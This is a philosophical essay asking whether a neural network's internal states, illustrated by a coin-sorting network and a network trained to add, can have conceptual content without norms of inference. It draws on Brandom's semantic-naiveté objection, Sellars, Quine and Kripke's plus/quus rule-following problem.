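# Can a neural network's internal states have conceptual content without norms of inference?

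## What is claimed when a network's state is said to have conceptual content

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, whose connections engineers adjust by training rather than by hand. Researchers who look inside these networks often say that one pattern of activity stands for a dog, or another for the end of a sentence. Philosophers have long argued over what would justify talking this way about brains. They disagree about what makes a physical state mean anything, and in particular about whether a state could have the kind of content that a judgement has without norms that determine what counts as a reason for what. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language, thinks that such content may be unintelligible without those norms. Many naturalists, who hope to explain meaning through natural science, think that it does not need them.

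Suppose a network sorts coins. A camera photographs each coin on a belt, the network processes the picture, and an arm drops the coin into a bin for copper or a bin for everything else. A pattern of activation in the middle of the network, K, arises when a copper coin is under the camera and sends that coin to the copper bin. Engineers who found K might label it "copper". What would have to be true for K to mean that the coin is copper, and not merely be one link in a causal chain from the light to the motor?

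Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A photograph therefore produces a list of activations at each layer, and K is a recognisable family of similar profiles in one layer's list, since two photographs rarely yield the same numbers. The weights start at random values. During training, engineers feed in photographs of coins whose metal they already know, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the correct bin and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds the network sorts the coins well, although nobody wrote K into the program. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes image networks in which early layers may come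 to work as edge detectors while later layers become sensitive to parts of objects. K would belong with the later layers.

K is a causal state, a physical condition of the machine that helps produce what the machine does next. If K also means something, philosophers call the physical state the *vehicle* and what it represents to be so (that the coin is copper) its *content*. Different vehicles can have the same content. "This is copper" and "Das ist Kupfer" are different marks that mean the same thing, and a second network with different starting weights might have a quite different vehicle for whatever K means. Engineers can read every number that makes up the vehicle, but those numbers alone do not determine its content. The dispute is about which further fact does.

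### Information, representation and concepts

"K means copper" can be a modest claim or a very ambitious one. The most modest version is that K *carries information* about copper. This requires only that the probability that the coin is copper given K differs from the overall probability that it is copper, or P(copper | K) ≠ P(copper). Suppose that three in ten coins on the belt are copper, but nineteen in twenty of the coins that produce K are. Then K carries a good deal of information about copper. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, find this undemanding usage fairly common in machine learning, where any hidden layer's activity counts as a representation of the input. In the same sense, heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. K would also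 carry information about reddish colour, the light that reaches the camera, and the bin into which the coin will fall, because causes and effects carry information about each other.

When a copper-plated steel coin comes down the belt, K arises. This looks like a mistake, but not an informational one, because K correlates very well with the class of coins that are copper or copper-plated, and this coin belongs to that class. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and then reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a lack of information cannot be what makes them wrong.

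*Representing*, the next grade up, allows for error. For K to represent the coin, there must be a condition the coin has to meet for K to be accurate, and K must be able to occur when the coin doesn't meet it. An assumption about what the state is for supplies this condition. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that a brain area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. If the area merely carries information, it signals "face or face-like object" and is never wrong. If its task is to help identify other humans, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. Similarly, if K's task is to get copper into the copper bin, K misrepresents the plated coin. But using the word "task" doesn't answer the hard questions of where a network would get a task and why that task should concern copper rather than whatever the camera cannot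 tell from copper.

At this grade, philosophers usually also require that the state play the right kind of role inside the system. K partly meets this requirement, because the example stipulates that K moves coins. Many real candidates have not been shown to do even that much. When researchers show that a simple formula can recover some fact from a layer's activations, they show that the information is there in a usable format, but the network may not use it.

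Writers can easily move from claims about information to claims about representation without noticing. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which large models converge on similar internal encodings because they increasingly approximate one underlying reality. They cited evidence that different models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren object that such agreement leaves open what any of the models represents. Two coin sorters might both encode copper coins close together and far from nickel coins, but their encodings could equally well have the content "copper", "reddish" or "copper or copper-plated". I think the objection holds against the evidence from similarity, but not against other evidence, such as evidence about what each encoding does in its system.

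*Conceptual content* is the kind of content that a judgement expresses. It can serve as a premise or a conclusion, and its parts recur in other thoughts. Someone who can judge that this coin is copper can use the same concept to judge that the wire is copper, or that copper is not an insulator. A state can misrepresent without involving any concepts. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is wrong about the tank, but nobody credits it with the concept of fuel. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom treats the ability to serve as both premise and conclusion as the mark of the conceptual. He allows that a machine or a pigeon that responds reliably to red things classifies them in the sense of sorting them, but he denies that it thereby applies the concept red, and the same is true of a parrot that squawks "red".

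Brandom then considers an intermediate case, a practice in which a certain noise is the *appropriate* response to red things, so that noises can be correct or incorrect. He still finds no concept there, because nothing follows from making the noise and nobody can ask for a reason for it. The coin sorter is in a similar position when engineers mark its outputs right or wrong. If Brandom is right, even a perfectly good standard of error for K would not be enough to give K the content that the coin is copper. On his account, K also could not have conceptual content alone, because a concept gets its content from its inferential relations to other concepts. A functionalist could accept this description of conceptual content and dispute only what makes a state fit to be a premise.

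### Reasons and causes

Suppose a collector believes that a coin is copper, either because she measured its density and got 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre, or because her father called all brown coins coppers and she never thought about it again. Either story could explain how she came by the belief, but only the measurement gives her much reason to think it true.

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), took a distinction of this sort from legal theorists, who separate questions of law from questions of fact and demand proof of both. The question of fact (*quid facti*) is how someone came to hold a belief, and the question of right (*quid juris*) is what justifies it. Brandom recalls, in *Reason, Genealogy, and the Hermeneutics of Magnanimity* (2012), that Kant accused John Locke of confusing the two and of writing "a mere physiology of the understanding". For K, one can answer the question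 of fact by citing weights, training photographs and light. The question of right is what would justify the judgement that the coin is copper, and one could know every weight in the network without having begun to answer it. One event can still bear on both questions. The density measurement caused the collector's belief and also supports it, so finding the cause of a belief does not by itself show that it lacked a reason.

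Wilfrid Sellars gave the setting of Kant's second question the name it still has, the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and challenge what others say. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that describing someone as knowing something places their state in this space, rather than giving an empirical description of it. His example is a person who reports "This is green" in front of a green object. The report may be as reliable as a thermometer's reading, but according to Sellars it expresses knowledge only if the speaker also knows that such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions.

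Sellars's thesis is about knowledge. Brandom extends it to content. He writes that to understand an utterance is to know what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it (Brandom 2018). This extension needs its own argument, because someone could accept Sellars's view that nobody *knows* a coin is copper without being able to justify it, and still hold that a state can *mean* that a coin is copper in a system that justifies nothing.

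### Two senses of inferential role

Sellars also argued that the statement that "rot" means red conveys that "rot" plays the role in German that "red" plays in English, rather than reporting a relation between a German word and a colour. By analogy, to say that K means copper would be to say that K plays the role in the network that "copper" plays in ordinary speech. But "role" can mean two things here, and philosophers have built rival theories on each. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with both an inferentialist account of meaning and the first explicit functionalist treatment of mental states.

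The inference from "this is copper" to "this conducts electricity" is a *material* inference, which is good because of what "copper" and "conducts" mean, not because of its logical form. It belongs to the *normative inferential role* of "this is copper", which covers whatever the claim would justify, require or rule out, whether or not anyone draws the conclusion. Brandom uses the example of a copper coin in *Reason, Genealogy, and the Hermeneutics of Magnanimity*. A speaker who calls the coin copper has committed himself to its melting at 1084 °C and may not call it an insulator, even if he has never heard of either fact.

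The *causal inferential role* of K consists of the transitions that K in fact tends to cause or result from. Suppose that no state in the sorter has anything to do with electricity, and that every copper coin in the training photographs was struck before 1950, so K now strengthens a state that responds to old dates. Then K's causal role lacks the step to conductivity, which is a good inference from "this is copper", and includes a step to "this is old", which is a bad one. Engineers could retrain the network until its transitions matched the good inferences. Functionalists and inferentialists disagree about whether that would be enough for K to mean copper or would only make K behave like a state that did.

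### What a naturalist may say about reasons

Naturalists can respond to the space of reasons in two ways. *Reductive* naturalists accept that there are reasons and contents, and explain them in the terms of natural science. On their view, K really does mean something, and its meaning consists in, say, correlations, a training history or a pattern of causes. *Eliminative* naturalists deny that there are genuine reasons at all, and accept only activations, weights and movements of the arm. Brandom asks whether the force of the better reason is an illusion produced by natural forces or can be understood in terms of them, which covers both options. But he uses the label "reductive" for the radical view on which talk of reasons is "out of place", so readers may think his argument applies to more naturalists than it does. He charges the radical view with semantic naiveté, because its proponents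 take the contents of beliefs for granted while explaining away the reasons for them. This charge applies most directly to eliminative naturalists, since reductive naturalists have at least promised an account of content, which may succeed or fail.

Eliminating reasons is also different from eliminating representations. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes eliminationism, the position that scientists should stop using the notion of neural representation altogether. Someone who took that view of networks would not attribute any content to their states, and so could not be naive about that content. Brandom puts the most pressure on the position that keeps the claim "K means copper" but drops the reasons.

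Three answers to the question about K remain in play.

- Content needs norms of inference: K means that the coin is copper only if it has a place in a practice where that claim can serve as a reason and stand in need of one.
- Information or function is enough: K means copper because of what it reliably indicates, or because of what selection or training gave it the job of indicating (the second version is teleosemantics).
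- Causal role is enough: K means copper because of the transitions it enters into within the system and, on some versions, because of its causal links to copper.

Brandom defends the first and names Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, who work with information and function, among those whose projects differ from his. He holds that internal states can have content, as spoken words do, if they have a suitable place in the practice of giving reasons. But he sees no conceptual significance in any of the neural events that he accepts lie between a visible fact and a report of it. K looks much like one of these events. The disagreement is therefore about whether K is the kind of thing that can have conceptual content, as well as what that content would be.

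Anyone judging a claim about K should first establish exactly which physical pattern, which content and which of the three grades it concerns. Most such claims become weaker once they are stated exactly, and a claim that K carries information about copper needs only the statistics. If the claim is that K has conceptual content, the next questions are where the content comes from and whether the explanation already assumes it by using the word "copper". After that, the question is what makes K's response to the plated coin a mistake. The next step is to compare what the three answers imply for this network, because they disagree about which facts matter. Experiments come last. A *probe* reads information out of the activations, and an *intervention* changes the activations and observes the effect on behaviour. Either can show that K lacks a feature that some account of content requires, but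 not which account is correct.

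## Ask where the content comes from: Brandom's semantic naiveté objection

In *Reason, Genealogy, and the Hermeneutics of Magnanimity* (2012), Brandom directs his charge of semantic naiveté at people who discredit beliefs by explaining where they came from. One of his examples is a young man who realises that he is a Baptist because his family and their friends are, and that a different upbringing would have made him an equally convinced Muslim or Buddhist. Brandom calls this a *genealogical* explanation, meaning one that explains how a person came to hold a belief but cites only facts that are no evidence for it.

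The word "belief" can mean a state that someone is in or the content of that state, and a genealogy explains the state. The young man's upbringing is no evidence about whether Baptist doctrine is true, since he would have had the same upbringing if it were false. He may well conclude that he was never entitled to the belief, although nobody has shown him that it is false. The discovery also doesn't change the content of his belief. He still believes what Baptists believe, since otherwise he would have nothing to doubt.

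Brandom's great genealogists are Karl Marx, Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud. A genealogist like them might trace a belief in the justice of labour markets to a bourgeois upbringing, or a belief in conspiracies to a childhood trauma. On a moderate reading, such causes distort people's reasoning, and people who learn about them can reason better. Brandom is interested in a more radical reading, on which people were never reasoning at all and mistook causes for reasons.

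Marx and Freud offered *local* genealogies, which cover a limited range of beliefs. A Marxist who unmasks the defenders of the labour market can still appeal to good evidence about wages. Brandom finds a *global* genealogy suggested in Nietzsche, one that covers every belief. Causes alone would then explain what people believe. A further genealogy would explain why people hide this from themselves, perhaps because needy and insecure animals like to think they are rational.

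### Harman's argument about moral facts

Brandom models the global challenge on an argument in Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977). *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains the argument with Harman's examples. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks that a proton has gone by. A passer-by sees some hoodlums set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton. According to Harman, the best explanation of the passer-by's thought includes only a prior belief that cruelty to animals is wrong, and it works equally well whether or not that belief is true. Harman concludes that we have a reason to believe in protons that we don't have for moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do belong in such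 explanations, because if the act had not been wrong, it would have been a different act, and the passer-by would not have condemned it.

The global version is about reasons instead of morality. People treat "this is copper" as a reason for "this conducts electricity". A global Harman would explain this by citing other things they treat as reasons, such as what they heard from a teacher or read in a textbook, without supposing that the first claim really is a reason for the second. If such explanations are always available and complete, nobody needs to believe in facts about what is a reason for what.

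Apart from questions about content, the global version is hard to justify on its own terms. Harman infers that people have no good reason to believe in anything the best explanation can do without. Both his conclusion and his method use the notion of a good reason, which is harmless as long as only morality is in doubt. But someone who doubts all reasons cannot claim to have a good reason for the doubt. They can at most argue that their opponents' position fails by the opponents' own standards.

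Brandom objects that the global version is semantically naive. Harman explains the passer-by's thought by a belief with a definite content, and he can leave it to others to explain how "wrong" got its meaning, because "cruelty", "animal" and all the other words keep theirs. The global version also explains attitudes by further attitudes, so it uses the contents of "this is copper" and "this conducts electricity" while discarding the reason relation between them. Because it does this for all vocabulary, no other words are left to supply the content.

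### The argument in steps

Brandom does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. The global genealogist explains all believing and inferring without supposing that anything is genuinely a reason for anything, and concludes that nothing is.
2. What the genealogist explains are beliefs, and a belief has propositional content: someone who has one takes something to be so.
3. States have propositional content only if norms about what is genuinely a reason for what govern them.
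4. So if the genealogist's conclusion is true, nobody has any beliefs.
5. The genealogist's own claims then have no content either, so if the conclusion were true, nobody could state it.

Premise 2 is hard to reject. Thunderstorms and whirlpools have causes, but nobody asks whether they are justified, because they do not take anything to be true. A genealogist who regarded beliefs as events of this kind could not unmask the reasons for them, because there would be none.

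The argument depends on premise 3, that content requires norms, which Brandom asserts without defending. He believes there is a good inferentialist argument for it, based on the view that a claim gets its content from its inferential relations, but writes, "I am not going to rehearse such an argument here." The charge that the genealogist's position defeats itself is therefore conditional on the claim that giving up norms of reasoning means giving up content, which the lecture does not prove.

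Brandom says he could argue that no account can make sense of content if it implies that speakers are *never actually entitled* to their claims. This is stronger than premise 3. Suppose that "this is copper" really is a good reason for "this conducts electricity", but that everyone who ever called anything copper did so on grounds as poor as those of the collector whose father called all brown coins coppers. The norms then exist, but nobody meets them. Premise 3 still allows these speakers to mean something by "copper", but the stronger claim rules this out if their other beliefs are no better founded.

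In an essay on Kant reprinted in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Brandom (2016) gives some idea of how one might defend the stronger claim. He credits Kant with the idea that explaining how beliefs can even purport to be about the world would also show that many of them are true. To establish this, one would have to show that nobody can entertain some contents without accepting others, and then that nobody can accept a whole body of contents without getting many of them right. Brandom finds the second step in Donald Davidson, who held that one can interpret creatures as having beliefs only by taking most of those beliefs to be true. But Brandom concedes that such an argument "may or may not work". Even if it did, it would not establish what the lecture needs, because a person can have many true beliefs without being entitled to them.

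### Three things the objection might mean

Readers could take Brandom to be making any of three points, which assume very different amounts.

On the weakest reading, Brandom's objection is a *demand for an account of content*. The genealogist must explain how to understand the contents of attitudes once the norms are gone. This demand assumes only that content needs explaining, not that premise 3 is true, and we can fairly make it of anyone who says that K means copper, including an inferentialist. But it doesn't refute anyone, and a genealogist who offers a causal theory of content has at least tried to meet it.

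Brandom could also mean a *charge of self-defeat* against people who deny that there are reasons but continue to make claims. This charge does need premise 3, and it will persuade only those who already accept that premise. Paul Churchland, who argued that a mature neuroscience would have no use for the notion of belief, answered a similar charge in 1981 with a parody. In it, a vitalist, who thinks that a special spirit makes bodies alive, argues that anyone who denies that this spirit exists must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to say anything. The vitalist has assumed the theory in dispute. A genealogist can similarly reply that her words get their content from somewhere other than norms, and Brandom would need an independent argument to show that they can't.

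Finally, he could mean the thesis that conceptual content requires norms in any system, which he does hold. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* he identifies the conceptual content of a state or expression with its role in reasoning, and he understands that role in terms of which inferences are proper. If the thesis is true, it counts against K's having conceptual content, even if the engineers who study K have never doubted that there are reasons. But the thesis restates premise 3, so the lecture cannot establish it, and its defence has to come from Brandom's positive theory of norms and inference.

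Agreeing that "K means copper" needs an explanation does not commit someone to any view of what the explanation will contain. They can therefore accept the demand without accepting the thesis, though accepting the first can easily lead someone to believe the second.

### Semantic purity, from Carnap to Fodor

Brandom also suggests why people overlook the question of content. They think of meaning and believing as two separate stages, where something first gives concepts their contents and people then use the finished concepts to form beliefs. This picture assumes what he calls *semantic purity*, the view that the judgements people make with a concept have no effect on its content.

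His model case is the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap, who had philosophers first choose a language and then choose a theory, a set of sentences in that language to accept as true. *Naturalized Epistemology and Positive Skepticism* uses unicorns to illustrate the different questions that belong to each stage. Whether unicorns exist is an *internal* question, which people ask within a language for physical objects and settle by investigation. Whether physical objects exist is an *external* question, which for Carnap amounts to whether to adopt that language. He thought people should decide this by how expedient and fruitful the language is.

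Someone designing a language for testing coins might, following Carnap, stipulate that "copper" applies to the element with atomic number 29. The stipulation would make it true that copper is an element, while measurements would show whether a given coin is copper. Philosophers call sentences that are true through meaning alone *analytic* and those whose truth depends on facts *synthetic*. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that there is no fundamental division between them. *Quine's Critique of Carnap's Distinction Between Internal and External Questions of Existence* identifies this claim as the main basis of Quine's objection to Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions.

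"Copper conducts electricity" could be part of what "copper" means or a discovery about copper, and nothing in the history of English settles which. English speakers did not fix the word's meaning before they began to investigate the metal. Their use of the word had to determine both what it means and what they believed about copper. Brandom's version of the lesson is that a two-stage account, in which speakers first fix meanings and then form beliefs, makes sense for an artificial language, whose designer can state the rules in a richer language that already has meaning, but not for natural languages or thought in general, because nobody can lay down their rules from outside.

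Some philosophers deny that Quine won this argument. Westphal (2015), in *Conventionalism and the Impoverishment of the Space of Reasons*, argues that Quine's criticism of Carnap's semantics fails and that Quine's own semantics is incoherent. Elliott Sober, in a two-part paper with Peter Hylton, argues that naturalists in particular should reject Quine's case against the analytic–synthetic distinction, and that Quine misunderstood Carnap's views on it.

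Even if Quine was right, his argument does not show that content requires norms, and Quine, a committed naturalist, did not think that it did. One can accept that use fixes meaning and belief together, and still describe that use in purely causal terms, as a set of dispositions to say certain things in certain circumstances. Brandom needs a further argument, which the attack on purity does not supply, that use described this way could not fix any content.

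Brandom names Jerry Fodor as a contemporary defender of purity. Fodor complained that philosophers such as Davidson conflated questions about meaning with questions about knowledge. Elsewhere Brandom compares the theories of Fodor and Dretske to a layer cake. The bottom layer explains how an inner state gets its content, without mentioning what the system accepts as true. The top layer explains what it is for the system to accept some of these contents, or to put them "in the belief box", as philosophers of mind sometimes say. On this approach, we would first explain how K gets the content *copper*, and only then ask whether the network judges that the coin is copper. Brandom prefers the reverse order, which he finds in Kant and Frege. He holds that concepts can be understood only through what they contribute to judgements, and that merely entertaining a thought means exploring what would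 follow if one accepted it.

Fodor may be committed to purity, but he did not take the contents of beliefs for granted. He proposed that they come from causal relations between inner symbols and things in the world. Brandom applies "semantic naiveté" both to people who never explain content and to people who explain it in a separate first stage. Failing to explain content is a fault on any view, but explaining it separately is a fault only if Brandom's one-stage view is correct.

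"Purity" has a similar ambiguity. Brandom sometimes describes it as doing semantics without any commitment to how things actually are, and he remarks that semantic externalists, who think content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, have cast doubt on it. But a theory on which K means copper because copper causes K already makes content depend on how things actually are, so externalism is no argument against Fodor.

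### Hegel's one-stage alternative

Brandom takes his own account from Hegel, who held that people determine the contents of their concepts as they apply them. Suppose a dealer believes that nothing green can be copper, and then finds a corroded green coin that passes every other test for copper. She must either deny that the coin is copper or accept that copper can be green, which changes the concept. No prior rule of meaning determines which she should do, and her choice will affect what people commit themselves to when they later call something "copper".

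Brandom's main model is the common law. Where no statute defines a notion such as strict liability, which is liability without fault, judges have only earlier decisions to guide them. A judge with a new case selects some of those decisions as precedents and explains how they support the verdict. The judge is answering to a norm, but also altering it slightly for later judges. One can always explain the verdict causally, for example by the judge's politics or breakfast, and the order in which two cases reach the court can affect the resulting law. Brandom denies that any of this shows that no norm was at work. In a later chapter, he observes that people who act on a norm are always doing other things too, since someone who turns on a light may also be alerting a burglar. A determined critic will always find contingent motives, whether or not the person also had good reasons.

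The legal model makes it plausible that a practice could establish norms even if everything in it has a cause, but it does not show that every state with content belongs to such a practice. In *Countering Postmodern Genealogies*, Ennen (2024) suspects Brandom of using something close to the genealogical method he criticises. Brandom explains logical concepts by their role in making ordinary concepts explicit, and Ennen points out that genealogists also explain things by their origin or function.

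### Naturalists who explain reasons without denying them

A reductive naturalist keeps the reason relations, so she has not discarded anything that content might need. The charge of self-defeat therefore does not apply to her, even if premise 3 is true. Similarly, in ethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* presents the dispute between moral naturalists and their opponents as one about whether moral properties are natural. If the wrongness of cruelty turned out to consist in the suffering it causes, cruelty would still be wrong.

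Brandom describes his target as any naturalistic explanation that does not appeal to *irreducible* normative facts, which fits her view. But for his argument to apply to her, he would have to show that content requires norms that nobody can explain in other terms, and premise 3 does not imply that. She still needs an account of content, though, and it would be circular to explain people's reasons by what they believe and then explain the contents of their beliefs by which reasons they have.

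Judging by Brandom's treatment of Ludwig Wittgenstein, a philosopher can give a genealogy of a practice without concluding that its norms are an illusion. Ennen reports that in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019) Brandom reads much of Wittgenstein's later work as tracing the practice of giving reasons to contingent facts about human bodies and natural history. Yet the lecture treats Wittgenstein as an ally who, like Quine, rejects semantic purity.

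### Whether activations debunk anything

Language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Sceptics often argue that such a model has no beliefs because it is only multiplying matrices. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) ask when a causal explanation would make a mental one superfluous. The two would have to compete, so that accepting one meant rejecting the other, and the causal explanation would have to be better. It is far from obvious that explaining someone's behaviour by neurons competes with explaining it by beliefs, so a sceptic who thinks the two kinds of explanation compete in networks has to say what makes networks different. The causal explanation is also not clearly better. "It multiplies matrices" fits whatever the model produces and so predicts nothing in particular, whereas the hypothesis that a model can track what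 other people believe predicts that it will succeed on further tasks that require this.

The coin sorter is a simpler case of this. Engineers can trace the arm's movement to K, and K to the light from the coin, without settling whether K means copper. If K's causal links to copper were what gave it that content, the engineers' explanation would already include some of the facts that gave K its content. Brandom would say that it includes no such facts, but his reason is his view of what content requires, and he would have that reason even if nobody had explained the arm's movement.

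An explanation by activations also need not be genealogical in Brandom's sense. The young Baptist would have had the same upbringing whether or not Baptist doctrine was true, but K would usually not have arisen if the coin had been nickel. Now suppose that the copper coins in the training photographs always lay on the left of the belt, and that K responds to position. This explanation does discredit relying on K to find copper, since a nickel coin on the left would also have produced K. But it does not settle whether K is a poor detector of copper or a good detector of position, which is a question about K's content.

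Debunking arguments do sometimes work. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that training on human descriptions of experience completely explains why language models produce such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the suggestion that the models have experiences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises a similar worry about a model that reports how confident it is. The mechanisms behind the report differ from those in people, so the report may not be evidence of confidence as it would be in a person. But this removes one piece of evidence for a state, and the state might still be the best explanation of something else the model can do. The 2024 paper considers this kind of inference from a model's abilities more promising, although it judges degrees of confidence to be at best a plausible explanation of what models could do at the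 time.

Some sceptical arguments claim that mental explanations are superfluous. Others claim that the system lacks something a mental state requires, such as a history of sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that anyone who claims this must defend the requirement, and that most proposed requirements are contentious. Brandom's thesis leads to an argument of the second kind, that K cannot mean that the coin is copper because the coin sorter has no place in a practice of giving reasons. Discoveries about the activations affect this argument only if they bear on whether the coin sorter meets that requirement.

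### What a causal theory of content would have to show

The debunker's best reply to Brandom is to reject premise 3 and hold that states get their contents from their causal roles alone. Harman defended a theory of meaning of this kind. If such a theory works, one can reject genuine reason relations without rejecting beliefs, and the genealogist can state her conclusion without undermining it. Brandom suspects that no such theory can make sense of content, so one that did would count against his view even if it were not true of human beings.

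To succeed, the debunker has to describe K's causal role without using the content that the role is supposed to explain. "K tells the rest of the network that the coin is copper" fails this test, and so does "K causes whatever a belief about copper ought to cause". A description in terms of light, weights and other activations passes. The description must also single out one content. In the current sorter, K would do the same things whether it meant copper or reddish metal, so the debunker must either find a richer role that separates the two or accept that K's content is indeterminate. A conceptual content can also serve as a premise, so K would have to lead to other states with content, and the theory must explain their content in the same way.

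A theory that managed all this would bring back some relations between contents. If one state means that the coin is copper and another that it is metal, the first content entails the second, whatever the debunker thinks about reasons. The debunker can answer that this entailment rules out the coin's being copper and not metal, but is not yet a norm about what to believe. Someone who notices that her beliefs entail an absurdity should often drop one of them rather than accept the absurdity. Harman insisted on this difference between what follows from a set of beliefs and what a person should infer. The debunker would then have to show that content needs only entailment, not norms of inference.

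Bad inferences are probably the debunker's hardest problem. Suppose again that the copper coins in the training photographs were all old, so that K strengthens a state that responds to old dates. If every transition that K tends to cause contributes to its content, then being old is part of what K represents, and the step from K to "old" is not a mistake. If only some transitions contribute, the debunker has to explain why this one doesn't. The natural answer is that it is a bad inference, but a debunker who denies that anything is really a reason for anything cannot say this.

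## Ask what would count as a mistake: rules, regularities and error

The step from K to "old" and K's response to the plated steel coin are mistakes only if each fails to meet some standard. If K counted as correct no matter what was under the camera, it would not represent anything in particular as being the case. The standard could come from a rule the system follows or from a regularity in its behavior. Brandom rejects both options in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), using two arguments drawn from Wittgenstein's later work.

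The first argument is a regress. Suppose every mistake breaks an explicit rule. A child who adds 48 and 37 and writes 75 has broken the rule "add the units, carry the ten, add the tens". But people can misapply a rule without realizing it, and a child who thinks carrying the ten means crossing it out will believe she has followed the rule. If applying a rule correctly always meant consulting another rule, such as one that explains carrying, the second rule would require a third, and so on, and nobody could ever add. Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on practices in which people already get things right or wrong without consulting a rule. Including the rule for addition in a network's input would not stop the regress, because the network would still have to process those words correctly.

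Brandom uses what he calls the *gerrymandering* argument against the obvious alternative, that the standard is a regularity and a mistake is a departure from it. Any finite run of behaviour fits many regularities. If a child does a hundred sums correctly before Friday, her answers fit the pattern "give the sum", but also the pattern "give the sum until Friday, then say 5". Whatever she says on Friday will continue some of the patterns in her earlier answers and break others. A theorist could say that only one of these patterns is the standard, but would then have to explain what makes it the standard, which is what appealing to a regularity was supposed to do.

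### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic then asks, as Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises it, what makes this person so sure that "+" used to mean plus and not *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
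- x quus y = 5, otherwise

For 57 + 68, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic but asks which fact about the person makes "+" mean plus rather than quus.

Suppose engineers train a network to add. It reads two whole numbers of up to three digits each and prints a number. The training data consist of all 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56, and plus and quus give the same answer for every one.

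Suppose one engineer wants a machine for plus and her colleague wants one for quus. Both give the training algorithm the same examples with the same correct answers. If they also start from the same random weights and present the examples in the same order, they will end up with identical networks. If both networks print 125 for 57 + 68, the first engineer will be satisfied and the second will report an error. The training data cannot determine which of them is right. Adding larger sums to the data would rule out quus, but not a similar function that departs from plus at a higher number.

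### What the network would do

The engineers can also run the network on sums that were not in the training data. According to a simple *dispositional* theory, the network means plus if, for any two numbers, it is disposed to print their sum. This theory seems to separate plus from quus, because a network disposed to print 125 for 57 + 68 is not computing quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections Kripke makes to such theories, concerning systematic errors, finitude and the normative character of meaning.

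Suppose the network forgets to carry whenever both numbers end in 9, so that it prints 388 for 259 + 139 instead of 398. If the network means whichever function its outputs match, then it means a function on which 259 and 139 make 388, and it has made no mistake. The theory was meant to supply a standard for the network's outputs, but under it every output the network is disposed to produce is correct.

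Real networks depart from plus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, report that language models add almost perfectly up to the length of the numbers in their training data, but that their accuracy collapses on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier research postpone the collapse, but none removes it. They regard the collapse as what we should expect given the plus and quus problem. However, nothing follows from Kripke's argument about what a network will print. His sceptic would have the same question about a network that never printed a wrong sum, and calling the collapse a failure already assumes that the standard is plus. The results do show that if we read a network's meaning directly off its dispositions, we would often not conclude that it means plus.

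The problem of finitude remains even if the network makes no errors. Suppose it prints the correct sum for all one million pairs of numbers it can take as input. Infinitely many functions agree with plus on those pairs and differ from it only for numbers with four or more digits. Boghossian (2015) bases his main argument in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* on the human version of this problem. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so nobody has a disposition to answer questions about them. Simon Blackburn had objected that even a glass has infinitely many dispositions, since it would break if struck here, or there, or slightly harder. Boghossian agrees but replies that these dispositions follow from the physical nature of the glass, whereas nothing in a person's nature enables them to grasp arbitrarily large numbers.

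Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means. Boghossian argues for the weaker claim that if natural facts alone determine what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. A naturalist could accept this for the network and say that it represents addition only up to 999. That seems reasonable for a small machine, but it is harder to accept for people, who take themselves to mean addition without any upper limit. Even so, 388 would still be the wrong answer to 259 + 139 if the indeterminacy affected only numbers nobody can process.

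Boghossian also argues that meaning cannot be identical to a disposition, because what someone means by "+" helps to explain why they are disposed to say "125", and nothing explains itself. A naturalist could avoid this objection by identifying meaning with the physical state that produces the disposition, which in the network would be some property of the weights. But she would still have to explain why that state means plus.

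### Ideal conditions

Dispositionalists can reply that only dispositions under ideal conditions count. A tired person may forget to carry, but when rested and free of distractions she would give the sum, and that is why her tired answer is a mistake. Kripke answers that some people forget to carry even when well rested and in pleasant surroundings. Dispositionalists also cannot define ideal conditions as those in which the person adds correctly, since this assumes the notion of correct addition that their theory is supposed to explain.

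Boghossian thinks that Kripke reaches his conclusion too quickly, because scientists might one day discover suitable conditions. But he doubts that any such conditions could be part of what it *is* to mean addition. Humans may add best in quiet, but another creature could also mean addition and add best in noise and harsh light. This objection applies to a theory that identifies meaning with one particular disposition. A more modest naturalist could hold that different dispositions fix the same meaning in different creatures. Boghossian accepts that his arguments from explanation and error do not refute this view, and he relies on finitude to refute it.

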